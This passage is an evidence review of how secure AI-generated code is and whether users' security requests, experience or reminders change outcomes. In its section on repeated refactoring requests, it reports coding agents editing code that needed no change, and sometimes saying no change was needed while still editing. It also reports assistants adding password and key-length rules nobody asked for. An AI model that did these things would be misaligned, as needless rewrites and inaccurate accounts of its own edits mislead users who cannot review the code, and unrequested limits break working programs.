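| Kharma and colleagues, five models from 2024 | Vulnerabilities in 4,000 programs | 202 | 241 | 258 |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | Working and secure programs | 56.1% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
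| Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra | Runs in which a known flaw returned | 25.7% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

With the two newer models, the vague request achieved most or all of what the specific one did. This helps users who know little about security, at least when they ask for something new.

### Where requests help less

The results are weaker for existing software, which agents often work on. Andročec notes that hints about the likely vulnerability left the security of the code essentially unchanged on the SusVibes tasks, which ask for new features in real projects. *RealSec-bench* (2026), another test set based on real projects, found mixed results for written security guidelines. They raised the share of GPT-4.1 solutions that were both working and secure from 6.67% to 9.52%, but the share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solutions that worked at all fell from 16.19% to 9.52%. There was no significant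 improvement across all the models.

Andročec suggests a reason for the difference. An agent that builds an application from scratch chooses its settings for cookies, passwords and error messages, so a request for security can influence all of them. In an existing project, someone has already made those choices, and the remaining flaws tend to be in the new feature's logic.

Specific advice also has to suit the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, a 2026 paper, describes a system that identifies the weaknesses a task is likely to invite and then warns the model about them. In one test on Python tasks, 90.8% of the resulting code was safe, compared with 40.1% when the researchers named weaknesses at random. A user who lists the same few famous attacks in every prompt may be doing something closer to the random version.

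Even listing the relevant security problems may not be the best way to word the request. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a summary of work at Stanford, describes SecureForge, which automatically improves system prompts. Among programs that passed their tests, 20.1% contained security flaws when the researchers asked for secure code and listed the problems to avoid, compared with 11.8% when they used SecureForge. The better prompts came from a process of trial and measurement that no ordinary user could carry out.

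Security requirements can also stop a program from working as intended. Farinha wrote a security manual and tested a tool that looks up relevant requirements in it and passes them to the model. On 28 BaxBench tasks, the share of working programs that withstood the attacks rose from 65% to 86%. But the number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

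Some of the failures were arguably improvements. One program rejected the test's password, `pass1`, because it required at least eight characters. Another would not start with an 11-character secret key. Real users might welcome such rules or find them a nuisance, but nobody had asked for them. Two other programs failed because of ordinary coding mistakes.

### Asking again and again

A user who doesn't know what to look for also doesn't know when to stop asking. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone keeps asking an agent to refactor code that is already in good order. Refactoring reorganises code to make it clearer without changing what it does. The test code consisted of 50 short Java programs and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row and never named a problem.

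Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, went through all 60 programs in a total of 3,000 turns. They left the code unchanged in only 454 of those turns. Most of the improvement in measured quality came in the first turn, but the models kept editing. On the short programs, the amount of code they changed before first leaving a program unchanged averaged between 8 and 31 times its original size, depending on the model.

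Agents also resumed making changes after they had stopped. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest on the short programs, at around the third turn on average, but it also made the most changes after stopping. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it also said that no change was needed. That figure may be too high because the researchers identified such statements with a keyword search, which could include cases where an agent truthfully described one part of a program as finished while improving another.

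The study deliberately simulated a very demanding user and measured edits rather than criticism. An instruction to refactor tells the agent to change something, whereas the agent can answer "is this secure?" with yes. The study therefore can't establish how often agents invent security problems when users keep asking about security. It does show that an agent's willingness to find more work is weak evidence that the work is necessary.

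Security requests can have similar effects. The login packages in applications without users are one example, although Andročec asked only once. The false alarms that Shahriar and colleagues produced with alarming context are another. Repeated refinement can also do harm. In an experiment Andročec cites, five rounds of AI refinement increased the number of critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%.

An experienced programmer can read a proposed change and reject it, but the organiser can't, and may accept a needless rewrite or learn to ignore warnings after too many false ones. Agents can give the more useful answer that no change is needed. In 378 of the 454 turns without an edit, they explicitly declined to make further changes, and in 214 they explained that the code was already good enough.

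## Which users ask

Premise 3 is that less experienced users ask about security less often. Many people would accept this without data. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, argues that less experienced developers often skip security checks because they don't know what to look for, while experienced developers are generally more aware of the risks. The club organiser is an example, since few people would ask about tampering before learning that text entered as a name can alter a database.

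But Glas and colleagues also warn that experienced developers trust generated code too much, and an engineer who plans to read the code later may see no other need to mention security in the request. A beginner may ask the assistant about everything. To find out whether experts or beginners ask more often, researchers would have to collect requests from people with very different amounts of experience and count the ones that mention security. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Logs of real conversations record how often people ask but not who they are, and researchers who observe people at work have mostly observed programmers.

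### Requests in real conversations

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT had written code in about 83,000 of them. The study removed any code from the users' messages in the English ones and had a language model sort the remaining text by purpose. The model put 21 opening messages under "secure coding", compared with 8,017 under "bug fixing" and 8,017 under "code generation".

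Those two totals are probably identical because the model often rated both purposes equally likely, and the researchers then counted the message under both. The sorting is also crude because it goes by a message's main purpose, so a request for a sign-up page with one sentence about tampering could easily count as code generation. The true number of security requests must be higher than 21, but it would have to be many times higher for them to be common.

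The researchers also looked at 1,214 English conversations in which a scanner had flagged ChatGPT's code. Only six later messages from users counted as secure coding. In other conversations, ChatGPT had written code that relied on modules (ready-made pieces of code) that don't exist, and none of the users whose conversations the researchers read suspected this. They typically kept asking about the error messages they were getting. People ask about problems they can see, and most vulnerabilities produce no error message.

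Users also rarely raised security first in DevGPT, the collection of shared conversations that Sajadi and colleagues searched. They can have done so in at most 33 of the 3,794 conversations, or under 1%. In one conversation, ChatGPT mentioned that prepared statements, which work like the placeholder in the sign-up page, protect against SQL injection. After learning this, the user asked ChatGPT to rewrite the code using them.

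Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, checked 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from DevGPT and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities. Users had supplied 25 of these, and ChatGPT had written the other 31. In September 2025 the researchers gave the affected files to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and asked about security. Each model found between 44 and 46 of the 56. The older models in the original conversations would have found fewer, but a user who pasted the same code into a newer assistant and asked about security would have learned of most of the flaws.

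A user can also ask once, in a context file, which gives a coding agent standing instructions that apply to every later request in a project. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 projects. About three-quarters explained how to test the code, but only 14.8% specified anything about security. Few complete beginners are likely to maintain a context file, so this is some evidence that users familiar with agents don't often ask either.

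### Engineers who knew and did not ask

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, so they could see both the requests and the people making them. Each engineer chose to write the part of a website that updates a user's profile, set up a new project, or fix a bug that put uploaded files in the wrong person's folder. One engineer did all three. The instructions didn't mention security.

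None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, even though they had just spent about half an hour discussing it and some had named the kinds of flaw that the tasks made likely. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number who left security out as 12. The authors may have confused this with a different result, since 12 of the 14 failed to catch any flaw that the task hadn't pointed out.

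Of the two who did catch something, one relied on her own knowledge. She had chosen the profile task, and when she read the agent's code she saw that it took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID number. The other relied on a habit of asking. After fixing the upload bug, he asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised attacks that overload a server, which he admitted he "didn't think of".

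Bappy and colleagues sorted the engineers into three cohorts, according to whether they started work before, during or after the period when AI assistants became common. The two successes came from different cohorts, and the researchers concluded that cohort did not reliably predict who would do well.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All 15 engineers had between one and five years of experience, so the study included no beginners and no veterans. The cohorts don't closely follow years of experience either, because two engineers in the "pre-AI" cohort had only two years each. With two successes among the 14 engineers observed, almost any pattern could be luck. The four observed engineers with a single year of experience caught nothing, but that is weak evidence for premise 3, because two successes distributed at random among the 14 would miss those four about half the time.

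Some observations from the study support the premise. More experienced engineers named kinds of vulnerability more precisely, while junior engineers more often saw security problems as something to catch in review. Several participants had devised their own safeguards, such as reusable prompts or limits on what an agent may do, and less experienced participants were the most likely to have none. But none of the engineers put their precise knowledge of vulnerabilities into their first prompt. They described what the code should do and left security for later, and most never got to it.

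### When people know that security counts

If someone had told the engineers that security mattered, they might have asked. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues hired 44 professional programmers with at least a year's experience of Java and told them that the assessment would cover security as well as correctness.

In this within-subject study, each participant did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and a different task without any AI tool. The researchers varied the order and which task was done with Copilot, so half the participants had Copilot for each task. One task was to open a secure connection to a server. The other was to let a program count the unread messages in someone's Gmail account with that person's permission.

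Only seven of the 44 participants mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had pasted a sentence from the task description. The other two asked deliberately, and both had rated their familiarity with security as high or very high. This suggests a version of premise 3 based on security knowledge instead of years of programming, but the researchers acknowledge that two people are too few to establish it.

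Asking did not always lead to safer code, either. One of the two asked Copilot to review the finished Gmail program, got several recommendations, including one about storing credentials safely, and ended the session without acting on them. The other gave Copilot the role of a security expert, but the code in its first answer still accepted any server's certificate as genuine, with a note to replace that part before real use. When this participant asked it to "double check", Copilot replaced the dangerous part.

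None of the 44 participants produced a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 people with Copilot wrote a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, but Copilot had no significant effect on security. Many participants could have improved their result on the simpler task with a one-sentence request for a security review. When the researchers later added such a request to the end of 38 saved conversations, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 programs that used outdated encryption or left the version unspecified. It also fixed 42% of those that failed to check the server's name, and gave relevant advice in nearly half of the rest. On the Gmail task it overlooked three of the flaws, so asking would have helped less there.

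### What an instruction changes

Knowing that security will count is still vaguer than having to secure one particular thing, and experiments on passwords allow a closer look at that difference. A website should store passwords only in scrambled form, as hashes, because anyone who copies a database of passwords in plain text, exactly as people type them, can log in as any user. Before hashing a password, the program should add a salt, a few random characters that differ for each user, so that attackers can't compute the hashes of common passwords in advance.

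Before ChatGPT existed, Naiakshina and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to build the registration feature of a website, and told half of them to store the passwords securely. Every student who wasn't told this stored the passwords in plain text. In a later experiment with freelance programmers, significantly fewer protected the passwords when they weren't told to.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, repeated both experiments with assistants available. They observed 21 students in 2023 and hired 80 freelancers in 2024. Some participants were told to use an AI tool of their choice, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both, and some were given neither instruction. Participants in every group could use an assistant. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 7 for features such as hashing and salting, and treated 6 as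 the industry standard. If a freelancer's submission left passwords unprotected, the researchers asked for a secure version and scored that too.

| Instruction (20 freelancers each) | Left passwords unprotected at first | Mean score, first version | Mean score, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 17 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
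| Both | 6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The paper's text gives seven unprotected solutions in the last group, but its detailed results show six, and only six is consistent with the paper's total of 41.

Adding one sentence about security cut the number of first versions that left passwords unprotected from 32 of 40 to 9 of 40. Telling people to use AI did not improve security by itself. The freelancers had developed software for nine years on average, but without the sentence only 6 of 40 protected the passwords at first, a proportion similar to the students' (2 of 10).

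Of the 15 freelancers who had received no security instruction and left passwords unprotected, 14 submitted hashed passwords once the researchers asked, and nine of those 14 reported using no assistant. They had the skill, or could look it up, but hadn't treated security as part of the job. They might not have predicted this about themselves, since 31 of the 40 freelancers who did receive the instruction said they would have stored the passwords securely without it.

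The student experiment shows how such an instruction reaches the assistant. One student, told to use AI and store the passwords securely, had never heard of salting but met the industry standard by asking ChatGPT and copying its answer. Another student with the same instructions had trouble installing the software library that ChatGPT recommended. They asked how to hash a password without it and got code that did so but left out the salt. The code scored 2. A third student, who had no security instruction, received several suggestions from ChatGPT, including a good hashing method. The student used all of them except that one, and later told the interviewer that they would have secured the passwords if the task had come from a company.

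Scores were higher than in the earlier freelancer experiment, where first versions averaged 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. Assistants may explain part of the rise, but the two groups came from different hiring platforms and worked several years apart. Freelancers who received the instruction still scored higher than those who didn't. Yardim and colleagues conclude that security instructions now also determine what programmers ask their assistants for. Newer assistants might hash passwords without being asked, but the freelancers' habits would be the same as before.

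### The missing beginners

The organiser has no employer to supply such a sentence, and may not be able to program at all. Hardly any of this research covers people like that. *Vibe coding* (2025), which analyses videos of people building software this way, included no non-programmers and says it is unknown how they would cope. The participants in Yardim and colleagues' password-storage study were computer science students.

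The nearest thing to a comparison is *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 people who vibe code. It included 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals. All three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-generated code and recognised its limitations, but they dealt with those limitations differently. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and only the group without a programming background included people who said they never do. The less experienced groups also relied more on prompting the assistant again and less on finding faults by hand.

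This supports premise 4 better than premise 3, because the survey measured whether people check code, not whether they ask an assistant about its security. People who check more might even ask less. A professional can read the code and may feel no need to ask, whereas someone who can't read it mostly has to ask the assistant or trust the code. Beginners' heavier prompting could be an advantage if any of it concerned security. But they mostly prompt again when something has visibly gone wrong, and the sign-up page appears to work, so they have little reason to ask about it.

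The answers are also self-reported. If freelancers can be as wrong about their own habits as the password experiment suggests, the true share of professionals who always check may be lower than 45%.

Among the people researchers have observed, a few habitually ask and a large majority, including many capable programmers, don't. The evidence therefore doesn't support a divide between novices and experts. Security knowledge may make people more likely to ask, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The engineers in the study by Bappy and colleagues failed to ask within an hour of discussing security. Complete beginners might ask even less often than professionals, but professionals ask so rarely that the difference can't be large, and nobody has measured how often beginners ask.

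This weakens premise 3, but it doesn't help the people the premise was about. The organiser is still unlikely to ask for criticism, and so is the programmer who has written video games for fifteen years. The argument for a new default has to include both.

### How much difference asking could make

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much would depend on a gap in asking, if there were one. Suppose that asking for security multiplies the expected number of scanner findings by 0.65, the ratio that Andročec estimated for a detailed security paragraph. If a share *s* of a group asks, the group's average is

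0.65 × *s* + 1 × (1 − *s*) = 1 − 0.35 × *s*

relative to a group in which nobody asks. Now imagine that 60% of experienced users ask and only 10% of beginners do. Both shares are made up. The last column assumes applications that would have 20 findings each if nobody asked.

| | Share who ask (invented) | Average relative to nobody asking | Findings per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced users | 60% | 0.79 | 15.8 |
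| Beginners | 10% | 0.965 | 19.3 |
| Either group, if the assistant treats every request as a security request | any | 0.65 | 13 |

The beginners have about 22% more findings than the experienced users (0.965 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.22). If the assistant treated every request as a security request, both groups would average 0.65 and the gap would close. Training could also close the gap by getting 60% of beginners to ask, but both groups would then have 15.8 findings instead of 13.

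The real gap is probably much smaller than in this example, because so few experienced people ask. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, only 2 of 44 professionals (about 5%) asked deliberately. If that rate held for all experienced users and no beginner ever asked, beginners would have less than 2% more findings. But on the same assumptions, a person who never asks would have 54% more findings than a person who always asks (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54), however long either has been programming.

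So a new default would do little to narrow the gap between how often novices and experts ask, because there may be hardly any gap. But it would improve nearly everyone's results if it worked as well as Andročec's paragraph did. The arithmetic also assumes that a request helps everyone equally, although the case of the student who asked for a hash and got one without a salt suggests otherwise. And the arithmetic counts findings before anyone has read the code. Thirteen flaws in an application are a smaller problem for someone who will notice five of them than for the organiser, who may notice none.

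## Controlled studies of code written with an assistant

Premise 4 is that less experienced users are less able to catch a flaw themselves, and step 5 concludes that they are more exposed. The finished code is a good test of both, as long as we compare it with code that more experienced users wrote with an assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant cuts the flaws in the club organiser's page from six to four, and those in a security engineer's page from three to one. The organiser is better off with the assistant, but the organiser's page still has four times as many flaws as the engineer's.

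Step 5 depends only on the comparison with the engineer. Most controlled studies instead compare people who have an assistant with people who work alone, which is more useful for deciding whether to use an assistant at all. Whether such a study finds that assistants make code safer or less safe, the result may neither refute nor support step 5.

### Five tasks with Codex

Papers on current agents still rely on the study by Perry and colleagues. Andročec credits it with establishing that code ships with the generator's defaults unless the user supplies the security requirement. The study had 47 participants and used a model from 2022, so it is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

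Most of the participants were students at two American universities, and the rest included programmers from four companies. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and the other 14 to work without one. They made the assisted group larger to see more of how people use an assistant. Everyone could search the web. The analysis covers five short tasks and leaves out a sixth that turned out to be too vague.

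| Task | Fully secure, with assistant | Fully secure, without | p-value | Limit for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 0.166 | 0.02 |
| Write a number with commas, in C | 21% | 14% | 0.254 | 0.03 |
| Add a row to an SQL table | 36% | 50% | 0.279 | 0.04 |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% | 0.562 | 0.05 |

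People with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C. In the encryption task, about half of them wrote insecure code, compared with two of the 14 people without it. Some used trivial ciphers that replace each letter with another.

The folder task shows how this could happen even to someone who mentioned the danger. One participant, who had been programming for 12 years but had never taken a security class, told the assistant not to open files outside a folder called `/safedir`. It returned code that checked whether the file's address started with `/safedir`. The address `/safedir/../private.txt` passes that check but leads outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one folder". The participant accepted the code. Only someone who knew what the dots mean would have seen that the check didn't work.

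Perry and colleagues give two other examples of people who submitted flawed code from the assistant. According to the paper's list of participants, these two were the most experienced programmers in the study. One had 44 years of experience and no security class. He submitted the signing code after testing that it worked. The other had 48 years of experience and had taken a security class, but left out the part of the encrypted message that reveals tampering because the assistant's code hadn't returned it. These are only two people, but they are a good reason not to assume that only less experienced programmers are at risk of submitting flawed code.

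### How much the numbers can support

The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for years of programming, student status and security classes. The model counts partly secure answers as secure on some tasks and insecure on others, so the p-values don't correspond exactly to the percentages beside them.

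Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but anyone who runs five tests has five chances of a false positive. Perry and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a limit of 0.01 for the smallest of their five p-values, 0.02 for the next smallest, and so on, and none of the five meets its limit.

Combining the tasks gives a stronger result, with p = 0.056. The odds of a secure answer with the assistant were about 0.53 times the odds without it. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so someone who would otherwise succeed half the time would succeed about 35% of the time with the assistant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from serious harm to none.

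The paper's abstract nevertheless says that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". That claim is easier to defend for particular kinds of answer, which the researchers also tested separately. For example, people with the assistant were significantly less likely to write a fully secure signature (p = 0.039). But only one of 33 people with the assistant (3%) and three of 14 without it (21%) wrote one. The researchers couldn't assess the answers of 12 people with the assistant and two without it. Among the rest, one of 21 succeeded with the assistant and three of 12 without it. Most of the others made the same fairly mild mistake of using a poor source of random numbers.

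The result closest to the sign-up page is also the least certain. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with the assistant wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it (p = 0.041). In the detailed results, the figure for those without it is 21%, or three people instead of one, and the statistical model's estimate fits three much better. If three is correct, chance would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

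The results on people's backgrounds are more useful for step 5. Across all the tasks, never having taken a security class multiplied the odds of a secure answer by about 0.52 (p = 0.049), almost the same as the estimated effect of having the assistant. More years of programming were also associated with safer code, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.059). So people who knew less about security tended to write less secure code, as premise 4 predicts. However, the model estimates a single effect of the assistant for everyone, so it can't show whether the assistant harmed these people more than others.

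The researchers also counted how often people copied the assistant's output. On the SQL task, people without security experience copied 25.3% of the outputs they received, and people with experience copied 6.7%. On the encryption task, the figures were 22.4% and 9.2%. The two groups hardly differed on the other three tasks, and nobody copied anything on the C task. Only ten of the 33 people with the assistant had taken a security class, so one or two of them could have changed these figures substantially.

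On every task, people with the assistant rated their code as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people who wrote insecure encryption code, those with the assistant rated their code's security 3.5 on average, and those without it rated theirs 2.0. But only two people without the assistant wrote insecure code on that task, so the pattern across all tasks is better evidence of overconfidence than this difference.

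### Two studies that found less harm

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 students, half of whom had an earlier Codex model as an assistant. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Programmers manage memory themselves in C, so a small mistake can let an overlong item name overwrite the data stored next to it.

Perry and colleagues looked for any difference between their groups. Sandoval and colleagues instead tried to rule out a large one. They used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment's side effects aren't much worse than the old one's. If μ₁ is the average number of severe bugs per line with the assistant and μ₀ is the average without it, the test tries to rule out

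μ₁ > 1.10 × μ₀

The researchers were willing to accept up to 10% more bugs. They acknowledge that software has no agreed limit and that they borrowed this one from other fields. For functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a program, the researchers ruled out a larger increase (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed basic tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

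Students with the assistant had fewer severe bugs per line, but they wrote longer functions and finished more of them. Their 204 compiling functions contained 451 severe bugs (2.21 per function), and the other group's 139 contained 290 (2.09 per function). Bugs per line are a reasonable measure of how carefully someone writes. But an attacker can use any severe bug in the finished program, so someone who writes much more code with the same number of bugs per line is more exposed.

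Students in the assisted group typed about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the bugs. The suggested code was therefore about as buggy as their own, which may be why adding it changed so little.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, gave each of 25 participants, nearly all students, two programming problems in C, one to solve with GitHub Copilot and one to solve without it. One problem was to write a sign-in function. The other, which proved harder, was to write a program to carry out the transactions listed in a file. The researchers looked for 11 kinds of flaw in the sign-in function and 12 in the transaction program, and scored each solution from 0 to 100, where 100 meant they had found none.

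On the easier problem, the median score was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder one it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without, so a typical solution had five or six of the 12 kinds of flaw with Copilot and seven without. Asare and colleagues suggest that people struggling with the harder problem stopped worrying about security and just tried to get something working, while Copilot's suggestions stayed as secure as before. If so, beginners would benefit, since more problems are hard for them.

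But a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Of the 17 people who solved both problems, eight wrote the more secure solution with Copilot and nine without it. The abstract presents the result on the harder problem as a sign that Copilot may improve security, but the data are just as compatible with no effect.

These two studies conflict with Perry and colleagues less than they seem to. Perry and colleagues' only C task was also the only one on which people with the assistant did no worse, and the confidence interval across all their tasks narrowly includes no effect. All three studies used versions of Codex, which mainly completed code that someone had started. Today's agents can build a whole sign-up page and fix their own errors, so the three studies can still show what kinds of mistake people let through, but not how often they do so now.

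### 159 freelancers and Gemini

A more recent experiment is larger and closer to the organiser's situation. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired freelance programmers to finish a small Python website where people register, log in, and keep a list of links. One group could use the free version of Google's Gemini, another the paid version, and a third no AI tools. After excluding 30 people who had used the wrong tools or none, the researchers had 53 in each group.

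They examined the 138 programs that worked for five kinds of flaw and gave one point for each kind that was absent. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant, and the averages conceal a large variation between flaws:

| Share of working programs with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
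| Poorly protected passwords | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checks on what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Gemini seemed to help most with passwords and SQL injection, the problems that the freelancers handled best without it. Nineteen people reported taking steps against SQL injection, but only four mentioned request forgery and two mentioned cross-site scripting. Freelancers can only ask about or look for problems they have thought of. Gemini evidently didn't make up for this, since nearly every program was still vulnerable to request forgery.

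More experienced programmers wrote safer code, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. An extra standard deviation of programming experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 according to the text, but by 1.23 according to the table of results. Both figures are statistically significant. A freelancer who would otherwise get the average score of 2.05 could expect about 2.5 with five more years of experience using the text's figure, or about 2.3 using the table's. Under both estimates, the typical veteran still left more than half of the flaws in.

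Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully substitute for programming experience, but their data support this less strongly than they suggest. In the same table, paid Gemini multiplied the odds by 1.54 compared with no AI, about as much as ten extra years of programming, or six if the figure in the text is right. The difference between paid Gemini and no AI is significant on its own (p = 0.025) but not after a correction for comparing several groups (p = 0.065). The effect of experience is more certain than the effect of Gemini, but this doesn't establish that experience matters more, because the study may only have measured its effect more precisely.

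The paper appeared in March 2026, but the paid group used Gemini Advanced, which Google launched in 2024, so these models are also well behind the current ones.

### Who gained from Gemini

If assistants harm novices most, people without security experience should have lost the most, or gained the least, from having Gemini. The average scores point the other way:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini | Change from no AI to paid |
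|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 (20 people) | 2.12 (17) | 2.68 (19) | +0.88 |
| Some security experience | 1.81 (27 people) | 2.04 (24) | 2.00 (31) | +0.19 |

Without AI, freelancers with and without security experience did equally well. With paid Gemini, those with no security experience did better than they did alone, and better than those with security experience who had the same tool. By this measure, both of these comparisons count against the claim.

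Jost and colleagues' study also doesn't establish the opposite, that assistants help novices most. They didn't test whether Gemini's effect depended on security experience. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that freelancers without security experience gained 0.69 points more from paid Gemini than those with such experience (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to +1.6). This difference could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were 0.69 points, a new study would need about 370 people across these four groups, instead of 97, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

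"Security experience" was also defined loosely. It could mean a single course or something done in spare time, which may be why it made no difference to the freelancers who worked without AI. Those with "no security experience" were still working programmers, all with at least a year of experience and most with several. They could fix broken code, look things up, and recognise a term like "hashing" when Gemini used it, so none of them was much like the organiser.

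To explain the pattern, Jost and colleagues suggest that people with security experience may have been overconfident and less attentive, while people without it may have relied more heavily on Gemini or asked it more directly about security. One participant without much security knowledge admitted to trusting Gemini's code because they couldn't tell whether it was insecure. That kind of trust helps when the assistant's code is safer than the person's own, but not when the assistant makes a mistake the person can't see.

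A participant in this study's paid group reported that Gemini's first answers for registration and login "showed no hashing or salting of passwords" and would have stored them in plain text. This participant already knew how to store passwords securely and checked each step. Someone without that knowledge could have kept the first answer, and the website would still have worked.

### Everyone knew that security mattered

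Jost and colleagues told all the freelancers to "pay attention to the security aspects" of the task and warned them that users would later be able to share their pages publicly. The organiser gets no such reminder, which is the most important reason for caution.

Other studies have the same problem. Perry and colleagues introduced their tasks as "security-related programming problems". Asare and colleagues told participants, aloud and in writing, to write secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, all 44 professionals knew that the researchers would evaluate security. Sandoval and colleagues are a partial exception. They told students that the study measured the assistant's effect on how people write code, but they recruited some of them from a course on application security.

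Reminders like these can change the outcome more than the assistant does, as one sentence about security did in the password experiment by Yardim and colleagues. Researchers have good reason to include such a sentence, because without it they may learn only that people who aren't thinking about security do little about it. But if premise 3 is true and novices ask less often, a reminder could remove that difference before the experiment begins.

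The reminder may also end up in the prompt. A freelancer who pastes the whole task description into Gemini is asking for security, even if they don't understand the request. This would explain why people without security experience did so well with paid Gemini, since they got the request from the researchers and some of the knowledge from Gemini. If so, the result would support changing the default, because a default could add the same request for people who have no researcher to remind them.

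Jost and colleagues can't check this because the freelancers worked remotely and the researchers didn't see their prompts. Perry and colleagues did see their participants' prompts, and only 1% mentioned security or safety. Those prompts came from about 4% of users, even though everyone knew the tasks were about security. Codex users had to write or copy each request into a separate box, often as a comment or a half-finished function, so the reminder had less chance of reaching the assistant.

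To test the whole argument, researchers would have to vary whether people have an assistant, whether anyone reminds them about security, and how much they know. Yardim and colleagues varied the reminder but let every group use AI tools. A study could also give users no reminder and instead vary whether the assistant's system prompt includes a security instruction. That would show directly whether such an instruction helps novices as much as one in the task description seems to.

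### What the organiser would have built alone

Studies that compare people with and without an assistant also have to decide what to do with programs that don't work. Jost and colleagues left out 21 of their 159 programs for this reason, and Asare and colleagues used only solutions that passed a basic test. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code*, recommend excluding broken code because it can distort the security results.

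The rule makes sense for judging code, but it can hide part of an assistant's effect on people. In the study of 44 professionals, twice as many people wrote a working Gmail program with Copilot as without it. If the extra people were the weaker programmers, their code would lower the Copilot group's average, even if Copilot had made each person's code safer.

It would also miss a new risk, because without Copilot those extra programs wouldn't have worked and nobody could have attacked them. The organiser is a more extreme case. Someone who can't program wouldn't write a sign-up page at all without the assistant, and would probably use a paper list or a ready-made form that a company maintains. The assistant's page could be safer than anything an average student would write and still put the members' email addresses at greater risk than the form would.

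The page may still be worth some risk to the organiser. But we can learn only so much about people who can't program from experiments with programmers, because people who can't program have no unaided code to compare with what they make with an assistant. For them, the useful comparison is between the same assistant with different defaults, or between their pages and the ones that experts build with it.

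Egli and Balebako also argue that a fair comparison between people and models requires the same instructions and working conditions, and a suitable match between the model's ability and the person's experience. Studies often fall short of this. In one comparison they describe, a single person wrote the human code for all 72 programming tasks. The more that person knew about security, the less safe the model would look by comparison.

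### Evidence from current agents

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial that measures the security of code people write with the agents of late 2026 and compares novices with experts. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, used 144 sources for its question about audiences and tasks. It found that 78% of them discussed vibe coding for novices or non-programmers and 53% discussed it for experts. These percentages show only which groups the sources discussed, and the review reports no finding on how the groups differ.

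The closest evidence comes from records of people using agents in their own projects. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project's history. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone.

Vibe coding is also common in these records. In 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. Agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, so the organiser's agent would probably not ask who is allowed to join the club.

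Human attention may explain part of the difference in these figures, since people who write code with an agent have to read some of it and can catch flaws. But the users chose how to work, so the kind of project could account for much of the difference. They may vibe code a new website, with its logins and forms, and take more care over a small change to an old program, which gives them fewer opportunities to introduce a vulnerability.

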